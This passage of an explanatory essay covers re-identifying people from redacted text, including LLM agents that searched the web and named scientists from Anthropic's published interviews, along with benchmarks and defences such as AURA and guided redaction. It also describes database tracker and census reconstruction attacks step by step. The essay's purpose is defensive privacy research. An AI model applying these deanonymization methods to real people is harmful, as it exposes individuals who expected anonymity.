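The Netflix method did badly here partly because it was built for ratings. Lermen and colleagues adapted it by recording which of 332 professional attributes each person had, which probably lost much of what the posts contained. For a closer comparison, they used film discussions on Reddit, splitting each person's posts between a general film forum and several smaller ones. They had a model turn the posts into ratings and gave the same ratings to both methods. At 99% precision, the new method found 2.8% of the matches and the Netflix method found none. At 90% precision, the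 new method found 3.1% of the matches for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

The test conditions probably make the attack look more successful than it would be against most pseudonymous users. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who openly link their accounts may reveal more about themselves in their posts. Everyone in the main test also had a matching account. A real attacker will often search for someone who has none, and any match proposed for that person is wrong.

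In another test, on Reddit histories, they estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, the attack could find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. The test was too small to support that estimate. To reach 90% precision, the attack would have to propose a false match for no more than about one in a million people without a matching account, but the test included only about 5,000 such people. Even if the attack produced no false matches among them, its true false-match rate could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000, in which case fewer than 2% of the proposed matches would be right.

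### Nine interview participants

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists. An AI interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project, and Anthropic had redacted some details before publication. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported the first attempt to identify the scientists.

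Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, first had a model select the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for each publication and explained how well the result fitted the interview. It reported high confidence in seven cases, and Li accepted six after comparing the texts by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. A matching thesis identifies its author, but a match only narrows the search if the paper has several authors. In several interviews, the project could be identified only by combining details from different answers, which the interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out.

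Li told Anthropic about the results and suggested withdrawing the data, at least temporarily. The company replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This reply addresses consent better than it addresses what participants expected, since a scientist who agrees to leave out identifying details may not realise that a description of a research method is an identifying detail.

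Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the same interviews. It named 11 people and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers rejected two of the names because they conflicted with the transcripts, which left nine of the 125 scientists identified. Ko and colleagues also tried the interviews and confirmed six identities, but could not tell whether these were the six that Li had found.

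All three teams checked their matches by hand, without asking the scientists. A checker can reject a candidate whose career contradicts the interview, but may accept a colleague from the same laboratory who did similar work. The checker may also see mainly the evidence that led the agent to the name, which makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Nine is therefore an estimate of how many people the agent identified. The next section covers defences that researchers have since tested on these transcripts.

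### How often does re-identification succeed?

Long before these experiments, some health-data researchers argued that famous attacks were misleading. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks that had re-identified real people. The attacks succeeded on 26% of records on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5% to 48%. Many of the datasets were small, and researchers had carried out most of the attacks to prove they were possible.

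Only two of the 14 attacks used data de-identified under an existing standard. In the one on health data, statisticians compared about 15,000 hospital records that met HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule with a commercial database of named people. The hospital system checked the proposed matches and confirmed two, or 0.013% of the records.

A 2015 correction to the review disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four authors worked as consultants on de-identification. They had a professional interest in showing that de-identification works, but this does not change the count. They warned that unpublished attacks could move the average in either direction, because a failed attack may seem too dull to publish and a successful one may embarrass the organisation that released the data.

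El Emam and colleagues discount the Netflix case partly because the ratings had dates, which Safe Harbor would have removed. That objection is weak, because Narayanan and Shmatikov found that an attacker who knew enough of a subscriber's less popular films could single out 84% of subscribers without dates. Safe Harbor's list does not cover films, so following it would have left the identifying combination of films in the data.

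More thorough treatment can protect detailed records. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes the release of insurance claims from 113,000 patients for the Heritage Health Prize contest. The publishers made values coarser and cut some of the longest claim histories. A simulated attack then re-identified 0.84% of patients.

In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones (2012) questioned the best-known attack, Sweeney's identification of Weld. He pointed out that the voter list she used covered only about 55% of the people in Weld's city, so someone missing from it could have had the same sex, birth date and ZIP code. Using census figures, he put the chance that Weld was the only such man at about 62%. In his view, the match was convincing only because newspapers had reported when Weld went into hospital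 and what the doctors found.

Barth-Jones treated the remaining 38% as the chance that the match was wrong. This overstates the doubt, because a match can be correct even if another man shares the same details. Rocher and colleagues, whose model allows for this, put the chance of a correct match at 77%. Barth-Jones is still right that an attacker with an incomplete list of the population cannot be sure that a unique match is correct. He called the assumption of a complete list "the myth of the perfect population register".

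Barth-Jones (2013), in *Ethical Concerns, Conduct and Public Policy for Re-Identification and De-identification Practice*, added that attacking one person, even when possible, would rarely be worthwhile because building a nearly complete list takes time, money and mathematical skill. Attacking many people might be worthwhile, but investigators would be more likely to notice. Sweeney, by contrast, told Health Data Management, in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that any unique combination found in both a named and an unnamed dataset can be enough to re-identify someone.

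### What depended on human effort

Some of the sceptics' case does not depend on how much effort re-identification takes. Barth-Jones calculated that under Safe Harbor, Weld's record would have matched about 7,300 other men in voter data for the wider area. If nothing else in the record distinguishes him, an agent cannot pick him out, however cheaply it runs. Removing information still works if the publisher removes enough of it.

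The lists are also still incomplete, because an agent cannot find people who have left no public trace. This gap matters less when a text contains many details. Four of Marta's details were enough to make a second match in a whole country very unlikely, so an attacker would not need a complete list to rule one out.

The arguments that re-identification is expensive and requires skill have weakened most. Barth-Jones cited a 2010 study of attacks using voter lists, in which the cost per person re-identified ranged from nothing to $17,000, depending on the state. Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. In a test on 338 Hacker News users, it correctly identified 226 and named the wrong person 25 times, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6. The two studies used very different data, and the Hacker News profiles were unusually revealing. But an attack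 on a single person, which Barth-Jones thought would rarely be worthwhile, now costs a few dollars if the text is detailed enough.

In distinguishing "can" from "will", he also assumed that someone has to decide to identify a person. The ordinary analysis tasks in InferLink show that an agent may identify someone without the user intending it. Contracts and laws against re-identification, which both he and El Emam recommended, are harder to apply to an analyst who receives a name without asking for it.

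The older evidence is of little use for judging redacted text. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* points out that none of the six health attacks in El Emam's review involved clinical notes. The 0.013% success rate comes from one set of structured records, attacked without language models. To find the equivalent rate for redacted notes, researchers would have to give current agents a large set of those notes and ask the hospital to check every name the agents propose.

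## Redacting text and measuring what survives

A redaction tool removes both names, the email address and the phone number from Marta's message, which is everything its rules cover. Developers usually score such tools by recall, the share of marked spans removed. Recall here is 100%, but the text still describes a Norwegian vet in Eastmere with twin boys and a cello.

Recall depends on which spans people mark before the test, so a detail nobody marked has no effect on the score. Garza and colleagues, for example, start from annotated spans and check whether a model masks each one and labels it correctly.

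Marking the indirect identifiers too would not solve the problem, because recall counts every span equally. Suppose a text mentions someone's sex, full birth date and postal area. One tool removes only the sex and another removes only the birth date, so both have a recall of one-third. If every value is equally common, the first tool leaves a birth date and postal area that fit an average of 0.35 Americans, so a match probably identifies the person. The second leaves a sex and postal area that fit about 5,150.

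Recall is also misleading when a text reveals the same fact twice. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who was nine when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. A tool that removes only one of these statements has a recall of one-half, but a reader can still get the person's age from the other, if necessary by looking up the iPhone's release year. The paper proposes scoring a tool by what a capable attacker can still infer. *RedacBench* (2026) applies the same idea to organisations' secrets as well as personal details.

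### Scoring the risk that remains

RAT-Bench, the test by Krčo and colleagues, estimates whether a reader could pick out the right person after redaction. It has six steps:

1. Draw a person from US census survey data and choose five of nine indirect identifiers, such as state, birth date, occupation and marital status. Keep the person only if a match on those five would be more than 90% likely to be correct.
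2. Add one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number or an address.
3. Have a language model write a medical consultation, a meeting or a chatbot conversation that mentions these details.
4. Run the redaction tool on the text.
5. Have an attacker, in this case GPT-4.1, guess each detail from the redacted text, and keep the correct guesses.
6. Count the person as re-identified if the attacker recovered the direct identifier. Otherwise, calculate the chance that a match on the recovered indirect identifiers would be correct, and count a success if it exceeds one in five.

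The calculation in the last step uses the model Rocher and colleagues built for census records, so a birth date counts for far more than a person's sex.

Krčo and colleagues wrote the details in three ways. A speaker might state plainly that she lives in California, say that she has been "in cali" for years, or imply it by mentioning that she takes the BART, a train in the San Francisco area. The texts with implied details contain no direct identifiers, because people don't realistically hint at a phone number. The table shows the share of people re-identified, with 100 texts for each kind of wording.

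| Redaction | Plainly stated | Unusual wording | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure, Microsoft's commercial service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

On average, redaction cuts the risk from plainly stated details by more than half but barely changes the risk from implied ones. Azure does best partly because it removes so much, including harmless words such as "patient".

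These percentages cover only people who were easy to single out before redaction, because the first step excludes everyone else. They are useful for comparing tools, but they do not measure what share of a hospital's patients are at risk.

The figures for implied details also depend on how strong the hints are. Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, rebuilt the test with data modelled on the Malaysian census. In their first set of texts with implied details, the attacker re-identified only 5% of people, even with no redaction. After they strengthened the hints in 61 of the 100 texts by hand, the rate rose to 35%. A low rate may therefore mean that the hints were vague, or that the attacker was too weak to infer the details from them.

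### Separating missed spans from aggregation

RAT-Bench records whether the attacker succeeded through a direct identifier or only through indirect ones. When the text stated details plainly, redaction tools usually removed the direct identifiers, so most of the remaining risk came from combinations of indirect ones. When the wording was unusual, direct identifiers caused most of the re-identifications for tools built on named-entity recognition, such as Presidio. These tools missed phone numbers given in pieces and names spelled out letter by letter.

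Most of the rise from 44% to 69% is therefore probably due to missed spans, which a better detector could catch. Chew and colleagues found the same weakness in OpenAI's Privacy Filter. After it redacted Malaysian English text, the re-identification rate was 18% for plain wording and 59% for unusual wording. Language models already handle unusual wording better. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Anthropic's redaction prompt, the rate rose only from 21% to 24%.

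Longer texts are also more likely to contain a missed span. If a tool misses 1% of direct identifiers and the misses are independent, a text with five of them has about a 5% chance of exposing at least one. If the tool misses 33%, the chance is about 86%. Krčo and colleagues measured 94% for a tool with roughly that miss rate.

Another test used texts that contained only indirect identifiers, so a missed name or phone number could not explain any re-identification. When the texts plainly stated nine of these identifiers, the attacker re-identified 60% of people even after Presidio had processed the text.

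But not all of the 60% is aggregation failure in the strict sense. Presidio's rules cover dates and places, so a birth date it leaves in the text is a missed span, even though a birth date is an indirect identifier. Most tools in RAT-Bench hid at least 30% to 40% of birth dates, and some did fairly well with states and race. The tools rarely hid more than 20% of the other attributes, such as occupation, education and marital status, which most were not designed to remove. To measure aggregation failure alone, a tester would have to remove by hand everything the tool's rules cover and then run the attack again.

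### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

A publisher can also use the attacker to decide what to change. This became practical once language models were good at guessing personal details from ordinary writing, which *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed they were. In one of its examples, a commenter mentions walking over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment contains no place name for a span filter to remove, but a model can work out that the writer lived in Glendale, Arizona, because a dancer in a shark costume became famous at the 2015 Super Bowl there.

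The rewriting method that Staab and colleagues proposed about four months later is a loop:

1. The publisher lists the attributes to hide, such as age, location and occupation.
2. One model tries to infer each attribute from the text and explains its reasoning.
3. Another model edits the passages that the reasoning relied on, preferably by making them more general. For example, "my husband and I" becomes "my partner and I".
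4. The models repeat the last two steps until the attacker can infer nothing on the list, or until they reach a set number of rounds.

The method can act on combinations of clues because the attacker reads the whole text and identifies the clues it combined. Staab and colleagues tested it on 426 profiles of Reddit users. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments, 66.3% after redaction by Azure and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. When GPT-4 rewrote the text repeatedly without an attacker's guesses, the final inference accuracy was about ten percentage points higher. Human raters found the rewritten text much easier to read than the text redacted by Azure.

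The 41.6% looks high partly because it counts vague attributes the same as precise ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still name the right country in 46.1% of cases but the right city in only 1.3%. Knowing someone's country usually reveals far less about who they are than knowing their city. Some correct guesses also rely on stereotypes, for example when a model assumes that someone writing about lipstick is a woman. Rewriting can prevent such lucky guesses only by changing the subject of the text.

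The more serious limitation is the list of attributes. Krčo and colleagues ran the loop on RAT-Bench with different lists and measured how many people the attacker could still re-identify:

| Attributes on the list | Plainly stated | Unusual wording | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the 15 used in the test | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Those 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| A random five of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |
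| Presidio's standard list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

With the exact list, rewriting nearly eliminates the risk from plainly stated details. With a third of the list, the rate is 44%, about what an average one-pass tool achieves at much lower cost. Adding ten unnecessary entries did little harm, so a publisher who is unsure should make the list longer. The 2% figure somewhat understates the risk, because GPT-4.1 was the attacker both inside the loop and in the final test.

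Marta's message shows how an incomplete list fails. If the list contains only name, contact details, location and occupation, the loop can hide them all and still leave in the text that the writer is from Norway, has twin boys and plays the cello. At the rates assumed earlier, a country of 60 million people would have about 2.4 others who fit, so a match to Marta would be right about 38% of the time, well above RAT-Bench's limit of one in five. If the list also included family, the loop would remove the mention of twins. About 480 people would then fit, and the chance would fall to 0.2%. The organiser would still have all he needs to know, which is that a cellist can come on Thursdays.

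A publisher can list every attribute in a dataset with fixed columns. Sánchez and colleagues argue that this is impossible for search queries, because almost anything a person types can help identify them. The same is true of interviews and chat messages, so a publisher has to build the list from each text.

### Fitting the list to each text

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents a tool called AURA that makes such a list. Before rewriting a text, AURA has a web-searching agent try to identify the writer from it. A model then groups the clues that helped, such as a research area, a set of software tools or a career stage, and adds them to the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues used.

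AURA next runs the rewriting loop for up to five rounds and compares the result with the original. It treats each changed passage as a blank and keeps the rest of the original wording. A model writes four sets of replacements for the blanks, and AURA chooses among them mainly by how little they reveal, using the amount of useful content to break ties.

Li and colleagues tested AURA on interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. They first attacked all 1,250 interviews and kept the 53 in which an agent had identified a particular person, or a small group such as a paper's authors, with checkable evidence. Three models with web search then attacked each rewritten version. An attack succeeded if any name it proposed matched the earlier identification.

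To measure how useful the rewritten text was, they listed facts about each person's background and how that person used AI. They paired every background fact with every fact about AI use from the same interview, which gave 4,758 pairs. For example, a pair might combine "health services researcher" with a habit of giving AI only tasks that are quick to check. A pair survived only if a model could still recover both facts from the rewritten text.

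| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Pairs of facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Rewriting loop by Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the standard eight attributes | 3–14 | 73–75% |
| AURA with a list fitted to each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |
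| Differentially private rewriting, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The ranges cover the three attackers and, for AURA, three rewriting models. Most of AURA's privacy advantage comes from the fitted list. With GPT-4.1 as the rewriting model, the attackers identified an average of 10.7 people when AURA used the standard attributes and 3.3 when it used the fitted list. They identified an average of 11 when the loop by Staab and colleagues used the same model and the standard attributes. Filling in blanks instead of accepting the loop's whole rewrite mainly helped keep the text useful, raising the share of pairs that survived from 66.3% to 72.7%.

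These rates are imprecise because they come from only 53 interviews. Even when an attacker identified nobody, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extended to 6.7%. Seven identifications are consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 25%, which overlaps the range for the older loop. AURA's advantage is still convincing because it appeared with all three attackers.

These rates also apply only to the 53 interviews that an agent had already identified, which were 4.2% of the full collection. Presidio's worst result, 40 out of 53, is 75% of those interviews but about 3% of all 1,250. A publisher needs both figures, because the 3% describes the average participant and the 75% measures how Presidio performs for the people who most need protection.

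### What redaction costs

Differentially private rewriting replaces words at random under a mathematical limit on how much the output can depend on each original word. At the strictest setting that Li and colleagues tried, no attacker identified anyone, but the sentences became nonsense and no pair of facts survived. The next setting left up to two people identifiable and kept 14.1% of the pairs. At the loosest setting, the method left more people identifiable and kept fewer pairs than AURA with a fitted list. These results suggest that this word-by-word method is poorly suited to detailed interviews. Differential privacy works better for statistics about many people.

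The usefulness score depends on what a researcher wants to know. AURA with a fitted list kept 96% to 98% of the facts about how people used AI, but only 70% to 75% of the facts about their backgrounds. A researcher counting how often people check AI's work would lose almost nothing, while one comparing chemists with biologists might lose the distinction the study depends on.

If the reader needs only the general topic, a summary may be enough. Krčo and colleagues tried a prompt from Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models. The prompt reduces each conversation to at most two sentences without names. In a sample of 50 texts, the attacker re-identified 4% of people when details were plainly stated and 1% when they were implied.

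Many studies of redaction measure the usefulness of the redacted text with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its short sequences of words match the original. A tool that protects people by deleting nearly everything gets a low score. Chew and colleagues found that on Malay texts, Presidio left 40% of people identifiable with a BLEU score of only 0.17, so it damaged the text badly without protecting people well. But like recall, BLEU gives no extra weight to the words that matter, so removing the one sentence a researcher needs barely changes the score.

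False details are another way to protect a text without deleting much. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) compared several such methods on 143 invented interviews. Each interview was based on a real person's public record, so the correct identity was known. Every person in this sample had already been identified by at least one attacker. The table shows the average success rate of 12 attackers, including newer models than those in the AURA study.

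| Change to the interview | Characters changed | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| False details in place of true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Redaction guided by earlier attacks | 2.64% | 35.1% |

Adding false details worked about as well as guided redaction, but it makes the data inaccurate. Several attackers also noticed the contradictions it created, dismissed them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

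For guided redaction, Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks, including the searches that had led to each person, to mark the passages that made those attacks possible. Like Presidio, it removes spans, but it selects them by what they contribute to an identification. This resembles the procedure for choosing which facts about the conductor's party to withhold, except that it uses records of attacks instead of a written list of sufficient sets.

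None of these methods protected everyone. The most successful attacker, Kimi K3, still identified 85.3% of people after Presidio and more than half after either false details or guided redaction. But Wen and Li's subjects had discussed their identity and work publicly on Reddit, so most other people would be harder to identify.

### Testing redacted text before release

The evidence suggests a test that a publisher can run on a sample before releasing the rest:

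1. **Choose the reader and the limit.** A stranger who sees only "from Norway" and "cello" has about 480 candidates for Marta's message. A fellow member of the orchestra might have four cellists to choose from, so even a random guess would exceed a limit of one in five. The publisher has to decide which of these readers the redaction must stop.

2. **Choose the texts.** Use an ordinary sample to estimate the overall rate and a separate set of unusually revealing texts to look for failures. The tester must know who wrote them, for example by recruiting volunteers. The texts should be in the language that the tool will handle in practice, because Presidio's failure rate on plainly stated details rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 texts without a single identification.

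3. **Use several attackers and let them search the web.** On the same text from Presidio, one of Li and colleagues' attackers identified 26 people and another identified 40. In Wen and Li's sample, GPT-4.1 Mini identified 42.0% of people from the unredacted interviews with search and 11.2% without it. Count refusals separately, because a model that declines to guess makes the redaction look safer than it is. Krčo and colleagues avoided GPT-5 as an attacker for this reason. Check the search records too, since a model may find the right name and then withhold it. Human reviewers are not a good substitute for these attacks. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 people to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and they did only a little better than chance.

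4. **Attack the original as well as the redacted version.** If the attacker cannot identify anyone from the original, its failure on the redacted version proves little. Run each attack more than once, because in Li and colleagues' repeated tests up to two results in 17 changed on the same day. Searching for details from an original text also reveals them to the search company, so the volunteers should agree to this first.

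5. **Find out why the redaction failed.** Remove by hand everything that the tool's rules cover and repeat the attack. If the attacker now fails, the problem was a missed span, and a better detector may fix it. If it still succeeds, the publisher has to remove or generalise details that the rules allow.

6. **Measure usefulness on the real task.** Give the redacted texts to the people who will use them, or check whether they can still recover the facts they need. For the orchestra, this means checking that the organiser can still draw up the rehearsal schedule.

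7. **Report risk and usefulness together.** A success rate alone treats a person with six possible matches the same as one with a million. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes reporting how many people the attacker cannot rule out, which makes that difference visible. The report should also count wrong names. In Wen and Li's tests, when an attacker had found the right person in its search results but chose a different answer, it named someone else 81.6% of the time, and that person could suffer for something a stranger wrote.

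8. **Repeat the test with newer models.** After Presidio's redaction, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 26.6% of the people in Wen and Li's sample. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 79.0% at its highest reasoning setting. A publisher can withhold future releases when a new model does better, but cannot take back texts that others have copied. The first release therefore needs to be well below the chosen limit.

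## Limiting what a series of answers reveals

A publisher can test a redacted text before release because the text doesn't change afterwards. An organisation that answers questions about its records has a harder task, because a reader can combine each answer with all the earlier ones. Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1970s, when databases began to release statistics about groups while keeping individual records secret. *Data Security*, by Denning and Denning, calls the defences inference controls and separates them from access controls, which restrict who may open a file.

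### Subtracting permitted counts

Ten members of Marta's orchestra answer a survey on whether they plan to leave. The organiser keeps each person's answer secret but lets anyone ask how many of the ten fit a description.

| Member | Sex | Instrument | Plans to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | F | Cello | Yes |
| Ines | F | Violin | No |
| Ruth | F | Violin | No |
| Clare | F | Flute | Yes |
| Priya | F | Horn | No |
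| Jonas | M | Cello | No |
| Owen | M | Cello | Yes |
| Karl | M | Cello | No |
| Tom | M | Violin | Yes |
| Sam | M | Flute | No |

Marta is the only woman who plays the cello, so the number of female cellists who plan to leave would reveal her answer. The database therefore refuses any count below two. It also refuses counts above eight, because a reader could ask about everyone who doesn't fit a description and subtract the result from ten.

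Someone who wants Marta's answer can ask three permitted questions instead:

1. How many women are there? Five.
2. How many women do not play the cello? Four, so exactly one woman does.
3. How many women either do not play the cello or plan to leave? Five.

The third group consists of the four women from the second question, plus Marta if she plans to leave. The group has five members, so she does plan to leave. Subtracting one permitted count from the other gives the forbidden count.

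Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, call a description like "women who do not play the cello" an individual tracker, because it helps to track down facts about one person. They also found general trackers, which work for everyone in the database. If there are n records and the smallest permitted count is k, any description that fits between 2k and n − 2k people is a general tracker. Here that means four to six people, so "women" qualifies. For any description C that fits too few people to be answerable:

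count(C) = count(C or women) + count(C or men) − 10

The two counts on the right include all ten members once and the people in C a second time. For female cellists who plan to leave, the sum is 5 + 6 − 10 = 1.

Raising the minimum count, k, does not help much. A general tracker can exist until k exceeds a quarter of the records, and using a pair of descriptions extends the attack to a third. In a 12-record example, Denning and colleagues recovered one professor's political donation from a database that answered only about groups of four to eight people. Trackers are also easy to find. An earlier analysis showed that often more than 99% of the possible groups would work as trackers if all values were equally common. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot keep its records completely secret while giving exact statistics about arbitrary groups.

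A minimum count has the same weakness as a span filter because it checks each question separately. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) made a similar criticism of the access controls of its time, which did not account for what information the database had already given out.

### How much noise prevents reconstruction

Publishing only group totals fails for a similar reason. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The county publishes only totals that cover two companies. With invented figures, four of them might be:

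| Companies in the total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both companies in North Bend | 17 |
| Both companies in South Bend | 28 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| Both publicly owned companies (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 20 |

The last two totals add up to 52, which counts North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend company once. Subtracting South Bend's 28 leaves 24, so North Bend's brewery has 12 employees. The other three companies must then have 5, 20 and 8.

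The calculation would give wrong answers if the county had added a small random error to each total. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large such errors have to be. Their database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether the person plans to leave an orchestra. An attacker asks how many people in a chosen group have a 1, and each answer is wrong by at most E. They proved two results:

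- An attacker with unlimited time, who can ask about every possible group, recovers almost every bit unless E grows in proportion to n.
- An attacker with realistic computing power needs only about n(log n)² random questions to recover almost every bit, if E is much smaller than √n.

In the proof of the first result, the attacker searches for any list of n bits that fits every answer to within E. At least one exists, because the true list fits. For the group of people whose true bit is 1, the published count is within E of both the true count and the count in the attacker's list, so those two counts differ by at most 2E. The attacker's list is therefore wrong about at most 2E people in this group. The same argument applies to the people whose true bit is 0, so the list has at most 4E errors in total. In a database of 10,000 people with answers wrong by up to 100, the attacker would be right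 about at least 96% of them.

The second result matters more in practice. For a database of a million people, √n is 1,000, so errors far below 1,000 would not stop someone who asked enough questions. The theorem describes how the noise must grow with the size of the database, but it gives no exact threshold for a particular one. The noise each answer needs also depends on how many questions the organisation answers. If it answers far fewer questions than it has records, it can add less noise.

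### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tested this kind of attack on its own data. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them about single blocks, which can have as few as one resident. Its main protection was to swap some households' records between places. The bureau was much stricter about releasing individual records because it assumed that totals reveal less than the records behind them. It published only a 10% sample of the records, with locations no more precise than areas of 100,000 people.

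*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2025) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild a record for each of the 308,745,538 people counted. Each record gave the person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Every published count is a sum over the records, so it gives an equation, and ordinary optimisation software can find records that satisfy all the equations. The simplest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, where no one table contains the full description of the resident. One table shows a single White resident, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic.

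Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables and would assign different identities to people. To test this, Abowd and colleagues calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. The objection fails for 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, because only one set of records fits their tables when ages are grouped into 38 bands. An attacker can confirm that the solution is unique without any secret data. In the other blocks, sex and age band are still certain, but some people's race or ethnicity is not. An earlier version with 32 tables reconstructed the records of 83 million people with certainty, and adding two tables on race raised that number by 14 million.

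The reconstruction contains no names, so the researchers matched it to commercial databases that listed people's names, addresses, sex and birth dates. They then checked whether the race and ethnicity they had inferred for each person agreed with the census. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2022 that the bureau had not compared its earlier results with chance. They simulated random guessing and found that it would produce most of the reported matches. Francis (2022) made the same point using real 2010 data in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*.

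Abowd and colleagues replied that Ruggles and Van Riper had inflated the chance rate by letting one common record match many people. They also added two guessing strategies to their own experiment. One was to always guess the most common race and ethnicity in the block, and the other was to guess each combination as often as it occurs there. The table shows how often each inference was right.

| People | Reconstruction | Most common | In proportion |
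|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone matched | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| People who stand out in their block | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

The second row covers people in the blocks with only one solution who have a unique combination of sex and age band and are not of the block's most common race or ethnicity.

The first row supports the critics, because always guessing the most common answer beats the reconstruction. But many of those correct guesses do not breach confidentiality. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White in 2020, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is White, even if she never returned a census form. The people in the second row are exposed because their own answers are in the tables. The reply therefore holds for these people, although the overall match rate never showed a breach.

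The 95.4% still overstates what a real attacker could have done with the commercial data. It covers only commercial records that placed the right person in the right block, about 37% of the file, and an attacker could not have told which those were. When the attacker starts with names and ages as accurate as the census's own, the whole group is 3.4 million people. The attack proposed a match for 2.4 million of them and was correct for 2.3 million, although the abstract mentions accurate inferences about 3.4 million.

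### When a refusal reveals the secret

A database can also use query auditing, which means giving exact answers but refusing any that would reveal a secret when combined with earlier ones. In the orchestra survey, an auditor would answer the first two questions about women and refuse the third, because either possible answer would reveal Marta's plans.

A refusal can reveal a secret too. Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim showed this in 2005 with questions about maximum values. Suppose the orchestra's treasurer will give the largest debt in any group of members, unless the answer would reveal what one person owes. The treasurer says the largest debt among Marta, Jonas and Owen is 90 euros. Somebody then asks for the largest debt among Marta and Jonas alone.

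- If it is 90 euros, the treasurer can answer. The reader learns that at least one of them owes 90 euros, but not which.
- If it is less, the answer would show that Owen owes the 90 euros, so the treasurer refuses.

A reader who knows the rule learns from the refusal that Owen owes 90 euros, which the treasurer was trying to hide.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim have the auditor decide without looking at the data, using only the questions and the earlier answers. The reader already has both, so they could have predicted a refusal and learn nothing from it. Some possible answers to the second question would expose Owen, so the treasurer has to refuse it whatever the true answer is. The drawback is that the treasurer also refuses when the true answer would have been harmless. If several readers might share what they learn, the auditor has to treat them as one person, so answering one reader's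 questions can force it to refuse questions that others need answered.

Visible redaction marks can leak information in the same way. If a tool blacks out only embarrassing diagnoses, each black bar shows that the patient has one, whereas removing every diagnosis hides this. Suppose the orchestra's chatbot is instructed to keep the party's venue from the conductor. It says no when he asks about the chapel and the school, but declines to discuss the boathouse, so he knows the party is there. It should have declined to discuss all three. The National Security Agency applied the same principle in *Halkin v. Helms* when it refused to say whether it had acquired any of the plaintiffs' messages.

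To test whether a filter leaks a secret, its builder can write several versions of a text or question that differ only in that secret. The filter is leaking if its redaction marks or refusals appear in different places across the versions.

### Rules that depend on what a person has read

In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed a rule for financial firms that also depends on what a person has already read. A consultant who advises one bank should not see a competing bank's confidential files, although either bank's files would be acceptable alone. The firm groups its clients into conflict classes, such as all the banks or all the oil companies. A consultant may read any client's files at first, but after opening one bank's files can no longer open another's. The consultant can still open the files of any one oil company. A firm that serves three competing banks therefore needs at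 least three consultants.

Refusals under this rule reveal nothing about the files, because they depend only on the conflict classes and what the consultant has already read. The rule also works for the two treasure cards, since a player may read either one but not both. With ten cards, the rule is stricter than necessary, because a player could safely read any nine but may read only one.

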